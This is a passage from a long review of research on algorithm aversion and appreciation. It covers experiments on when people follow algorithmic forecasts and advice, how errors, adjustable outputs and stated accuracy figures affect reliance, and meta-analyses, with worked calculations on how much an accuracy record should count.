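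The consequence is easiest to see with numbers. Let *P*(*e*) be the penalty that someone attaches to an error of size *e*. The best forecaster for that person is the one with the lowest expected penalty:

expected penalty = sum over all possible errors of *P*(*e*) × probability of *e*

Suppose an algorithm forecasts tomorrow's temperature and always misses by 4 degrees, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A human forecaster is exactly right on 40% of days and misses by 9 degrees on the other 60%. Three people who penalise errors in different ways would compare them like this:

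| Penalty for an error of *e* | Algorithm | Human | Preferred forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*² (large errors count extra) | 16 | 48.6 | Algorithm |
| *e* (every degree counts the same) | 4 | 5.4 | Algorithm |
| √*e* (each extra degree counts less) | 2 | 1.8 | Human |

Someone with the square-root penalty prefers the human, even though the human's average error is 5.4 degrees and the algorithm's is 4. The human is off by 9 degrees on 60% of days, but this person minds a 9-degree error only one and a half times as much as a 4-degree one. The human is exactly right on the other 40% of days, which brings the human's average penalty below the algorithm's.

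When participants chose between two models with the same average performance, they preferred the one more likely to make a perfect or near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to be badly wrong. In another experiment, participants were willing to pay more to upgrade to such a model, even though it didn't raise their expected earnings any more than the alternatives did.

Dietvorst and Bharti also varied how predictable the outcome was. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but in the less predictable tasks even that strategy rarely gave an exact answer. Participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as outcomes became less predictable, including people who recognised that the algorithm did better on average. The square-root penalty could explain this. If the algorithm misses by 2 degrees and the person by 4, the penalties differ by 0.59. If noise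 adds 10 degrees to both errors, the penalties differ by only 0.28. The algorithm is still 2 degrees closer, but its advantage feels about half as large, so a small hope of getting the answer exactly right can outweigh it.

Part of the problem may lie in how designers build algorithms. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) gives the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with high numbers more common. Many statistical models minimise squared error, which here means predicting the mean, 3.2. That prediction can never be exactly right, while 5, the most common number, is the most likely to be. Across 16 studies, participants tended to predict the most common value, to stick to values that could actually occur, and to prefer models built with diminishing sensitivity to error.

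Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of errors. A contestant who wins only by guessing the exact number should choose the forecaster who is exactly right more often. A manager ordering stock usually loses more money as the error grows, and will lose money by choosing the forecaster with the larger average error.

However, the wish for exact answers doesn't explain all of the 2015 results. In the MBA task, most people who had seen both forecasters bet on themselves, although on average they thought the model was more likely to be nearly right. The wish for exact answers also can't explain why Prahl and Van Swol's participants reacted more strongly to bad advice from a computer than to the same advice from a person, unless they also believed the person was more likely to be exactly right next time.

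### Letting people change the forecast a little

The best-known remedy gives users some control over the algorithm's output without changing the algorithm. In their first study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a laboratory to predict the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a maths test. Everyone learned that a statistical model was available and that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was within five percentiles, and $1 less for each further five percentiles of error.

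One group of participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, and only 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% chose it. A fourth group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it however they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people in the first group who made their forecasts without seeing the model's.

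The low figure of 32% is striking because these participants had not seen the model make errors. They had only read its average error, and the instructions gave no matching figure for their own accuracy. An average miss of 17.5 percentiles may well sound poor to someone who doesn't know that people typically do worse. But every group read the same figure, so the study can't show whether it discouraged anyone from using the model.

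People chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could move them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. A change of 2 percentiles can do almost nothing about a typical miss of 17.5, so if people wanted control to correct the model's errors, fewer should have chosen the model under that limit. They didn't even use the full 2 percentiles, moving the forecasts by 1.3 on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, however small.

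This remedy does little harm to accuracy, because moving a forecast by 2 percentiles can never add more than 2 percentiles to its error. In the third study, which had 818 participants, people who relied on their own forecasts in the second round missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2. Even if every adjustment of 2 percentiles had gone in the wrong direction, the average error would have been about 20.2, still much lower than that of people's own forecasts.

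Limited changes reduced measured accuracy even less. In that second round, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9, statistically indistinguishable from the model's 18.2. Those who chose to adjust it without limit missed by 20.3. Because people picked their own method in this round, the groups may have differed in other ways. But the results were in the same direction in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods at random. Unlimited changes made forecasts significantly worse than the model's own, and limited changes made no detectable difference.

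So the remedy made people follow the model more, and their accuracy rose because the model was better than they were. There is little sign that they knew which forecasts needed changing, since their adjusted forecasts did not clearly beat the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues add that tight limits on adjustments could do harm where users have important information that the algorithm lacks.

The third study also tested whether people would keep using the model after learning how it had performed. After ten forecasts, participants saw their earnings and the average error of the method they had used, then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some form. Of those who had been free to adjust it, 30% now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged. Dietvorst and colleagues read this as a sign that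 adjusting the model improved people's opinion of it. But the participants who had to use it unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they learned only about the model's errors.

Letting people adjust forecasts makes them more willing to use another person's forecasts as well as an algorithm's. In the experiment with 2,014 people, the option to move forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The option appears to ease a general reluctance to commit to imperfect judgments other than one's own.

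### How quickly people come back

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tracked people day by day through an adviser's failure. Their 449 online participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 14 days and earned real money. Each morning they saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, and decided how many cups to make. From day 3, an adviser recommended a number, which they could accept or ignore. The advice matched demand exactly until day 7, when the adviser recommended ten cups and nobody bought any.

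All participants received advice of the same quality, but one group believed that it came from a human expert and the others that it came from an algorithm, with or without a short explanation. The shares who took the advice were:

| Adviser | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, no explanation | 58% | about 92% | 54% | 65% |
| Human expert | 56% | about 75% | 56% | 58% |
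| All five groups together | 60% | 85.5% | 61% | 66% |

Ben David and colleagues report a 16.3-point gap between the two separate groups on day 7 and a 41% fall in the use of the unexplained algorithm. The table's day 7 figures for these groups are estimates calculated from those two numbers. People made their day 7 decisions before they knew the advice was wrong.

The algorithm lost about twice as many followers as the human expert, but only because it had gained more during its perfect run. The day after the failure, people followed the two about equally, and by day 10 slightly more followed the algorithm, though the difference was not significant. The result looks like algorithm aversion if judged by the size of the drop, but not if judged by how many people still followed the algorithm afterward.

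Either way, many people reduced their reliance on the adviser too much. By day 8 it had been exactly right four times out of five. A participant working alone could expect an exact answer at most about one time in three, because demand could take at least three different values even when the weather forecast was correct. The day 7 error was also easy to make, since the forecast was for sun and customers bought eight to ten cups on sunny days. A sensible participant without an adviser would probably have lost nearly as much. Three days later, overall use had recovered by only about a fifth of the drop.

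One group read that each recommendation came "with 90 percent certainty", which is close to a stated accuracy figure. This made people more willing to follow the advice at the start, with 73% doing so on day 3, compared with an average of 57% for the other versions of the algorithm. After the failure, use fell by 21% in this group, against 41% for the unexplained algorithm. Use fell even less, by 16%, in a group that read which data the algorithm had used but saw no accuracy figure, so being warned about errors may not explain why people forgave them. Both differences from the unexplained algorithm only just reached statistical significance, so they are weak evidence for any particular wording.

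On day 11 the game introduced an autopilot, which let people hand over the decision for their stand without seeing the recommendation. Use of the adviser jumped to 94%, which conflicts with the idea that people reject algorithms they can't adjust. But the stakes were only a few dollars and the autopilot saved effort, so the result may not apply to decisions that matter more to people.

A more recent experiment, Han and Ko's *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025), measured trust instead of use. It gave 294 South Koreans who had invested in funds three rounds of hypothetical investment advice. Advice that lost money in round 2 lowered trust by almost one point on a seven-point scale, compared with good advice. Before round 3, some of the people who had received the losing advice read an explanation of what had gone wrong.

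| Experience in round 2 | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Bad advice, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Bad advice, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

In Han and Ko's study, trust recovered from an error almost as fully without an explanation as with one. Han and Ko conclude that explanations repair trust, because trust rose more between rounds 2 and 3 in the group that received one. But the two groups that had seen an error ended at practically the same level, so the larger rise must come mainly from a lower starting point in round 2.

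Han and Ko found that people trusted algorithmic advisers somewhat more than human ones throughout, with no significant difference in how trust in the two changed from round to round. This result does not support the idea that an algorithm's error does more lasting damage than a person's. But participants invested no money, and someone who reports renewed trust might still hesitate to follow the next recommendation.

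### More use or better decisions

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. If attitudes and behaviour follow a bell curve, this would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 59th percentile of the untreated group. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55, which would move a typical person to about the 71st percentile. Capogrosso and colleagues consider it promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful and to describe the task in more objective terms.

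These figures measure how far aversion fell, not how much decisions improved. Both recommended approaches could make a poor algorithm more popular as easily as a good one, since neither gives users any information about its errors. The evidence for adjustable forecasts is stronger, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured accuracy and pay as well as use, and all three rose. But their model already forecast better than the participants did. If it had been worse, offering adjustable forecasts would probably still have attracted users, but made their forecasts less accurate.

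## Experiments with no record shown: the same advice labelled human or algorithmic

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied how people treat an algorithm's advice before seeing any of its errors. In most of their experiments, they gave all participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Because only the label differed, any difference in the weight participants gave the advice must come from what they already believed about algorithms and people.

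### The same number under two labels

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then read advice of 163 pounds and guessed again, with a chance to win $10 for an accurate final guess. The man weighed 164 pounds. The advice was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study. One group read that it was the average estimate of past participants, and the other read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both labels were true, because taking an average is a very simple algorithm.

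Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people (d = 0.42). For example, if someone first guessed 143 pounds and the advice was 163, the higher weight would move the guess to 152 and the lower one to 149. The correct answer was 164, so these guesses would be off by 12 and 15 pounds, while fully adopting the advice would have left an error of one pound.

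The label also affected confidence. Participants rated the chance that their guess was within 10 pounds of the truth. After the advice, this rating rose by almost 9 percentage points in the algorithm group and by 4.5 in the other group. People who were more comfortable with numbers gave the algorithm somewhat more weight (a correlation of 0.21). Older participants gave it as much weight as younger ones did.

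The next two experiments used questions on which an algorithm might seem out of place. In one, people forecast where ten songs would rank on the Billboard Hot 100 chart. In the other, they read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, looked at a photograph of a possible partner, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much Julia or Mike would enjoy a dinner date with them. A later experiment repeated the photograph task with students.

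| Task | Participants | Whose advice the "human" group thought it was | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people in another study | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Photograph task, students | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

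The gap is always between 0.12 and 0.16, even for predictions about romance. The student experiment also had a third group of 52, who could choose their adviser, and 39 of them (75%) chose the algorithm. Their choice is weaker evidence than the first three rows of the table because the alternative was a single fellow student, and people might prefer a calculation to one stranger's guess without being especially fond of algorithms.

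Researchers in the field expected the opposite result. Logg and colleagues showed the romance experiment to 119 of them, recruited through personal requests and the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and offered a better chance at a $100 bonus for better predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would put 0.14 more weight on the human advice, but people had put about 0.12 more on the algorithm's. Senior researchers were as wrong as graduate students. The researchers may have been generalising from experiments like those of 2015 to a setting where nobody had seen the algorithm make a mistake.

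### A stranger's forecast or one's own

The 2015 experiments mostly asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own, while the label experiments compared two outside advisers. To find out how much this difference matters, Logg and colleagues gave the airline task from the 2015 paper to 403 people, none of whom saw any forecasts before choosing. Half chose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's estimate or their own, and the other half chose between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's.

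Most people chose the algorithm in both comparisons, 88% when the alternative was a stranger and 66% when it was themselves. Average confidence in the algorithm was practically the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale, but confidence in the human was higher for oneself (2.86) than for a stranger (2.53).

The 88% figure should be treated with some caution, because the instructions described the algorithm as a sophisticated model that experienced transportation analysts had built, and gave no similar endorsement of the other participant. Most people who read that description would sensibly pick the model.

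### National-security professionals

The last main experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors. Everyone guessed the weight in the photograph and then estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formially begin leaving the EU before July 2017. Advice on the three events came from an online forecasting tournament, and the advice was again labelled either human or algorithmic.

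The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic than to the same advice labelled as human. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the roughly 30% usual in experiments on advice.

The experiment does not establish why the professionals took less advice. Distrust of algorithms is an unlikely reason, since they discounted human advice too. They also reported knowing no less about algorithms than the online group did, and people who reported knowing more took less advice from either source. Logg and colleagues mention an earlier finding that attorneys gave less weight to advice on likely verdicts than law students did. The simplest explanation is that people who make forecasts for a living are confident in their own. That confidence might be justified on the questions about sanctions and Brexit, but it is harder to justify on the other two, which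 were about car deliveries and a stranger's weight.

To measure how this affected accuracy, Logg and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to an event happening and not happening. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. Professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled human, but lay people were more accurate when it was labelled algorithmic, and chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference (p < .001). Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm.

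Three events are a thin basis for that conclusion. The advice scored as follows:

| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 cars | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Britain begins to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice scored an average of 0.68 on the three questions, worse than the 0.50 that answering 50% to all of them would have scored. Because an event either happens or doesn't, moving towards the advice improves a forecast only when the advice is closer to the outcome than the forecast was. On the sanctions question, anyone who started above 12% became less accurate by doing so. The professionals' resistance to advice would have helped them there and hurt them on the Tesla question, and the overall result depends heavily on which events the researchers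 happened to pick. A government analyst who ignores the average of a large forecasting tournament will probably do worse over hundreds of questions, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much worse.

### Was the extra weight too much?

Participants in the photograph task gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45, which was probably too low even though it is close to the usual benchmark of 0.5. That benchmark suits a single adviser as accurate as the user, but the advice here was the average of 415 guesses, and averaging removes most of the individual error.

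Suppose each person's guess has the same error variance and the errors are independent. The average of *n* guesses then has 1/*n* of that variance, and the formula for the best weight gives

best weight = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/*n*) = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

The weight a participant should put on the advice is 0.5 for one adviser, 0.98 for the 48 people behind the romance advice and over 0.99 for the 275 behind the song advice. An error that everyone shares, such as a tendency to guess too low, doesn't change this weight, because no mixture of the two estimates can remove it. Being unusually good at the task lowers the weight only slightly. A participant whose typical error was half that of other people should still have put a weight of about 0.92 on the average of 48 guesses.

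On average, no group relied too much on the algorithm, and the people who thought the advice was human relied on it far too little. Whether a low weight was a mistake for the algorithm groups depends on what they knew. In the song experiment, participants in the human-label group were told that the advice combined 275 people's forecasts, which was a good reason to follow it closely, but they gave it a weight of only 0.21. Participants in the algorithm-label group were told only that an algorithm had produced the estimate. They would have done better with a weight near 1, but they had no way of knowing that.

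Logg and colleagues ran a further experiment, with 671 people, to deal with this problem. One group learned that their advice came from one person picked at random from 314, and the other that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. This time the two kinds of advice differed in quality, and participants had some information about the difference.

| Adviser | Weight people gave | Best weight | Shortfall |
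|---|---|---|---|
| One random person | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Algorithm based on 314 people | 0.34 | about 1 | 0.66 |

Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but its weight fell much further short of what it deserved. They therefore showed both algorithm appreciation and severe under-reliance on the algorithm. The shortfall of 0.66 may slightly overstate their error, because they were told that the algorithm was "based on" 314 estimates, not that it simply averaged them, and a cautious participant might have allowed for a bad algorithm. Even so, people seem to have adjusted very little for one adviser drawing on 314 times as many guesses as the other.

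Nearly all the advice in these experiments was good, so giving it more weight nearly always helped. The experiments therefore can't show whether labelling advice as algorithmic would also lead people to follow wrong advice.

### Harder questions and bad advice

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) varied both task difficulty and advice quality. Across three experiments, a total of 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, received advice and estimated again. They were told the advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

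In the first two experiments, the advice was always exactly right. Participants in the first gave the algorithm about 0.11 more weight than the crowd, and the gap was 0.036 wider on hard pictures. In the second, 514 people each received both kinds of advice. The algorithm's advantage averaged 0.07 and came almost entirely from the hard pictures. On easy ones it was 0.027, too small to distinguish from zero.

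This extra preference for the algorithm on hard pictures is probably real, since it appeared in all three experiments, but it is small, at between 0.035 and 0.038. In the first experiment, people gave 0.15 more weight to advice of either kind when the picture was hard, about four times the extra weight given only to the algorithm, so difficulty mainly made people more willing to take advice from either source. Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard people considered the weight guess and how much advice they took, but they only asked about difficulty, while Bogert and colleagues varied it.

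In the third experiment, the advice was right for half the pictures and twice the true number for the other half. People gave the bad advice less weight, by about 0.11 when they thought it came from the crowd and a little over 0.14 when they thought it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues interpret the difference to mean that people penalized the algorithm more for bad advice, which would fit the idea that people hold machines to a higher standard.

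The same numbers can be read more favourably. People followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, and this gap was slightly larger for the algorithm than for the crowd, which suggests that they were slightly better at judging the algorithm's advice case by case. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .043), so neither reading should carry much weight. People were also responding to advice that looked implausible next to the photograph, so the result tells us little about how they react once they know that an algorithm was wrong.

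### How appreciation and aversion fit together

The 2015 and 2019 papers have opposite titles but largely compatible results. Nobody in the label experiments had seen the algorithm err, and most of the 2015 participants who had not seen the model's forecasts also bet on it. The confidence ratings were similar too. In Study 3b of Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence at 3.75 in the model and 2.92 in themselves. In the 2019 paper, people choosing between the algorithm and themselves in the same task gave average ratings of 3.72 and 2.86.

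People also chose the algorithm less often when the alternative was their own judgment rather than a stranger's, by 22 percentage points in the 2019 airline experiment. In Study 3b, watching the model make forecasts had cut the share choosing it by 14.5 points. The figures come from different samples, but they suggest that people's attachment to their own judgment is at least as big an obstacle to using a good algorithm as their reaction to its errors.

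A third difference is in how the researchers measured reliance. Someone who puts a weight of 0.4 on an algorithm's advice and 0.25 on a person's shows algorithm appreciation when reliance is measured by weight on advice, as in the first experiment. But they still trust their own estimate more than either. If they had to rely entirely on the algorithm's forecasts or their own, as in the second experiment, they might well choose their own, which would count as aversion.

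How a study measures preference can even reverse the apparent effect of feedback. In earlier studies where people forecast from a set of facts about each case, as in the MBA task, they preferred algorithms until they received feedback on outcomes, and then preferred humans. Studies in which people extended a series of past values into the future found the opposite. But the first group of studies asked people to choose a forecaster, while the second asked them to take advice. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) had people choose a forecaster for a series of past values, and the contradiction disappeared. It seems to have come from the difference between choosing and taking advice, not from the kind of forecast.

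Darrah, Cheung and colleagues found the same difference by accident in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*. They wanted to test whether combining human and algorithmic advice would reduce aversion, so they first needed to produce some. In two preregistered studies, they gave people identical advice under different labels, with feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect. People showed no aversion and gave the advice more weight if they believed that an algorithm had produced at least part of it.

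These results suggest that seeing errors isn't enough to turn people against an algorithm, though errors may still do some damage. People could discount an algorithm's advice more than a person's after a mistake and still rely on it at least as much, as in the lemonade-stand experiment. Prahl and Van Swol also found a sharper drop for the computer, although their participants were taking advice and didn't have to choose a forecaster. The evidence supports only that people tend to start out favouring an algorithm over an unknown person, that a visible error can reduce this advantage, and that the reduction is clearest when they must make a single choice between the algorithm and a human.

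A second experiment by Harvey and De Baets is perhaps the most useful for anyone who publishes accuracy records. They showed people how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were, and found that this guidance could eliminate the effects of feedback.

### Averages over hundreds of comparisons

Two large meta-analyses published in 2025 cover a much wider range of tasks, including medical diagnosis, job interviews and restaurant service. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and don't think the task requires attention to a person's individual circumstances. They call this the capability–personalization framework.

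People preferred the AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and the human everywhere else (d = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to the AI would be at about the 61st percentile of responses to a human in the first case and about the 31st in the second. MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the authors works, gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of the first case. Its *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) illustrates the second with patients who prefer a human doctor even though an AI is better at identifying skin cancer, because they feel that medical decisions depend on their particular situation.

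The framework fits most of the label experiments, since guessing a stranger's weight doesn't require individual attention. The romance experiment is harder to explain, because predicting whom Julia will find funny sounds very personal, yet people still relied more on the algorithm's advice. Perhaps they would have felt differently if the algorithm had been choosing a partner for them.

Results vary a good deal even under the favourable conditions of capable AI and impersonal tasks. One check in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* leaves out eight extreme results, and the average under these conditions is again 0.27. But the range that should contain four out of five new study results runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study that met both conditions could easily find mild aversion.

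Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small overall preference for humans (d = −0.21). Their published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives a range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the result of a new study, so the average is of very little use for predicting any one result.

Results vary partly because studies compare the AI with different kinds of people. The average was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01, or essentially no preference, when the human was a non-expert. About four-fifths of the results used an expert, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly compared their algorithm with ordinary participants and acknowledged that people might prefer a human expert to an algorithm. This difference is another reason why two fair summaries of the research can reach opposite conclusions.

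Aversion was also weaker in more recent studies:

| Period | All responses | Judgments of ability | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the latest period people no longer judged AI less capable than humans, but they still liked it slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it. The first two rows of the table include only 43 results combined. The change may also reflect what researchers chose to study, since the table compares different experiments rather than following the same people over time. The most recent articles date from 2023, so the last row can't show how several years of everyday use of chat assistants have affected attitudes.

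The two meta-analyses have opposite findings on robots. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards robots (−0.83), though from only 13 results. Because the direction of the preference depends on which studies are included, it is a poor guide to how people will treat a new system.

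Neither analysis shows how people react to errors they have seen. Qin and colleagues included both the 2015 and the 2019 papers, and tested whether results varied with factors such as the type of AI, the study design and the country's unemployment rate, but not with whether participants had watched the AI make mistakes. Their framework could allow for this effect, because an error might lower a person's opinion of the AI's capability. But the capability ratings came from coders who scored each type of task, not from participants. In the airline experiment, people who had seen the model's forecasts and people who had not were doing the same task, so a single rating for that task can't explain why they bet differently.

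Zehnle and colleagues recorded how the AI's performance compared with the human's where they could. Aversion was strongest when the AI was worse (−0.53), weaker when the two were equal (−0.23), and too small to distinguish from zero when the AI was better (−0.11). People seem to respond to relative accuracy, although these comparisons are between different studies and only 35 results involved a better AI. For 275 of the 440 results, the analysis has no information on which performed better, so preferring the human may have been sensible in those cases.

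## Speed-dating predictions: a stated accuracy figure against a few observed results

People who have read a model's accuracy record may find that its accuracy on their own cases is different. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on how people combine a stated accuracy figure with a short run of results.

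### Told 95%, shown 80%

Participants predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each one, they read about one of the two people, including what that person wanted in a partner and how they had rated their date. Participants predicted whether the person wanted to see the date again, saw the model's yes-or-no prediction, and then gave a final answer. This let the researchers calculate how often participants changed their answer when their first prediction differed from the model's.

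The first experiment had 1,994 online participants. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and saw this figure beside every prediction. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 other cases. They then chose 40 dates on which all four models gave the same answers, so only the stated figure differed between groups.

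After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. They then predicted the other 20.

Before this feedback, people with no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model on about 75% of dates and switched to its prediction in about 30% of disagreements. A figure of 60% or 70% made little difference, while 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching and 4.9% of the variation in trust, which participants rated from 1 to 10. After the feedback, these shares fell to 1.4% and 0.8%. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect.

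Those percentages make the decline in the stated figure's effect look steeper than it was, because the share of variation explained depends on the square of the gap between groups. If individual differences stayed about the same, the fall from 6.1% to 1.4% means that a summary of 20 results shrank the gap in switching to √(1.4 ÷ 6.1), or about 48%, of its original size.

All ten groups agreed with the model more often after the feedback, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. In the 2015 experiments, by contrast, people who had seen a model's errors were less willing to bet on it. One likely reason is that Yin and colleagues' participants never learned which predictions were wrong. They saw their own total beside the model's, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well as the model.

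How the model's score compared with participants' own seems to have mattered most. Some participants who had read a stated accuracy of 60% scored between 60% and 80%. The stated figure gave them a reason to ignore the model, but the feedback screen showed that the model had scored higher than they had, and their switch fraction then rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. Yin and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, and the design can't fully separate the effects of the two scores because every participant saw both.

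In the second experiment, 757 people read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and it then got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. People who had read 90% followed the model more than people who had read 60% if it got all 20 right, but there was no detectable difference if it got 55% right. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated figures of 50% and 90%, and the stated figure had an effect even after the model got only 55% right. Better observed results also made people follow the model more, whichever figure they had read.

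It makes sense for a stated accuracy figure to lose much of its influence after the model scores 55%, or 11 out of 20. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score that low only about six times in 100,000, so a user who sees this result should suspect that the stated figure doesn't apply. If the model is barely better than a coin toss, there is little reason to switch to its answers.

### How much should 20 cases count?

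Suppose a model was right on 750 of 1,000 past cases, and then gets 11 of 20 right before the user's eyes. If the record applies to the new cases, each case counts equally and the best estimate of the model's accuracy hardly moves:

(750 + 11) ÷ (1,000 + 20) = 74.6%

A user who treats the record as worth only 20 cases starts from 15 right out of 20 and ends up much lower:

(15 + 11) ÷ (20 + 20) = 65%

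Someone who gets 70% right alone and can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong should keep following the model if its accuracy is 74.6% and stop if it is 65%. If its true accuracy is still 75%, someone who stops will get five fewer answers right in every 100, on average.

Disappointing runs are common in samples this small. If a model has a true accuracy of 75%, about 21% of people who each try it on 20 cases of their own will see it get 13 or fewer right, a score of 65% or worse. A score of 11 or fewer is rarer, at about 4%, but a widely used model would still produce many such runs.

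However, the estimate of 74.6% assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones. A loan model tested during a boom may do worse in a recession, and testing it on more cases from the boom won't show how much worse. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju) points out that models perform differently on data unlike those used to test them, so accuracy on one dataset is an unreliable guide to accuracy on another.

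We can put a number on this doubt. Let *p* be the recorded accuracy, *s* the record's own sampling error and *d* the typical difference in accuracy between the recorded cases and a new set. The record is then worth about this many new cases:

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*s*² + *d*²) − 1

For 750 right out of 1,000, *s* is about 1.4 percentage points. The user's estimate after seeing 11 of 20 depends heavily on *d*:

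| Typical difference between old and new cases (*d*) | Cases the record is worth | Estimate after 11 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 74.6% |
| 2 points | about 320 | 73.8% |
| 5 points | about 70 | 70.5% |
| 10 points | about 17 | 64.3% |

So treating 1,000 recorded cases as if they were 20 is a bad mistake if the record applies, but it is about right for someone who expects accuracy to shift by 9 or 10 points. More cases of the same kind would barely help that person. A record that broke accuracy down by month or type of case would help much more, because it would show how much accuracy tends to vary.

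The speed-dating results can be used to estimate how much weight people gave the stated figure. If someone treats a record as equivalent to *n* observed cases and then sees 20 more, the effect of the record shrinks to *n* ÷ (*n* + 20) of its original size. The effect on switching shrank to 48%, which implies that *n* was about 18. The same calculation for reported trust gives about 14. Both estimates are rough, because switching may not rise steadily with estimated accuracy, and the feedback also taught people about their own ability.

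A weight of 14 to 18 cases suited this experiment, although it sounds far too low for a record based on 500. Yin and colleagues had chosen the dates so that models with records of 60% and 95% both scored 80%, so the stated figure could be wrong by 15 or 20 points. Participants didn't know this, but anyone who trusted the record completely would have misjudged the model. The researchers think it is probably desirable for people to rely on their own experience when real cases differ from the test data, but warn that early mistakes could turn people against an accurate model.

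*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people revise their opinion of an AI too slowly. In the experiment, 240 people answered ten questions in each of three tasks with help from a simulated AI, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next one.

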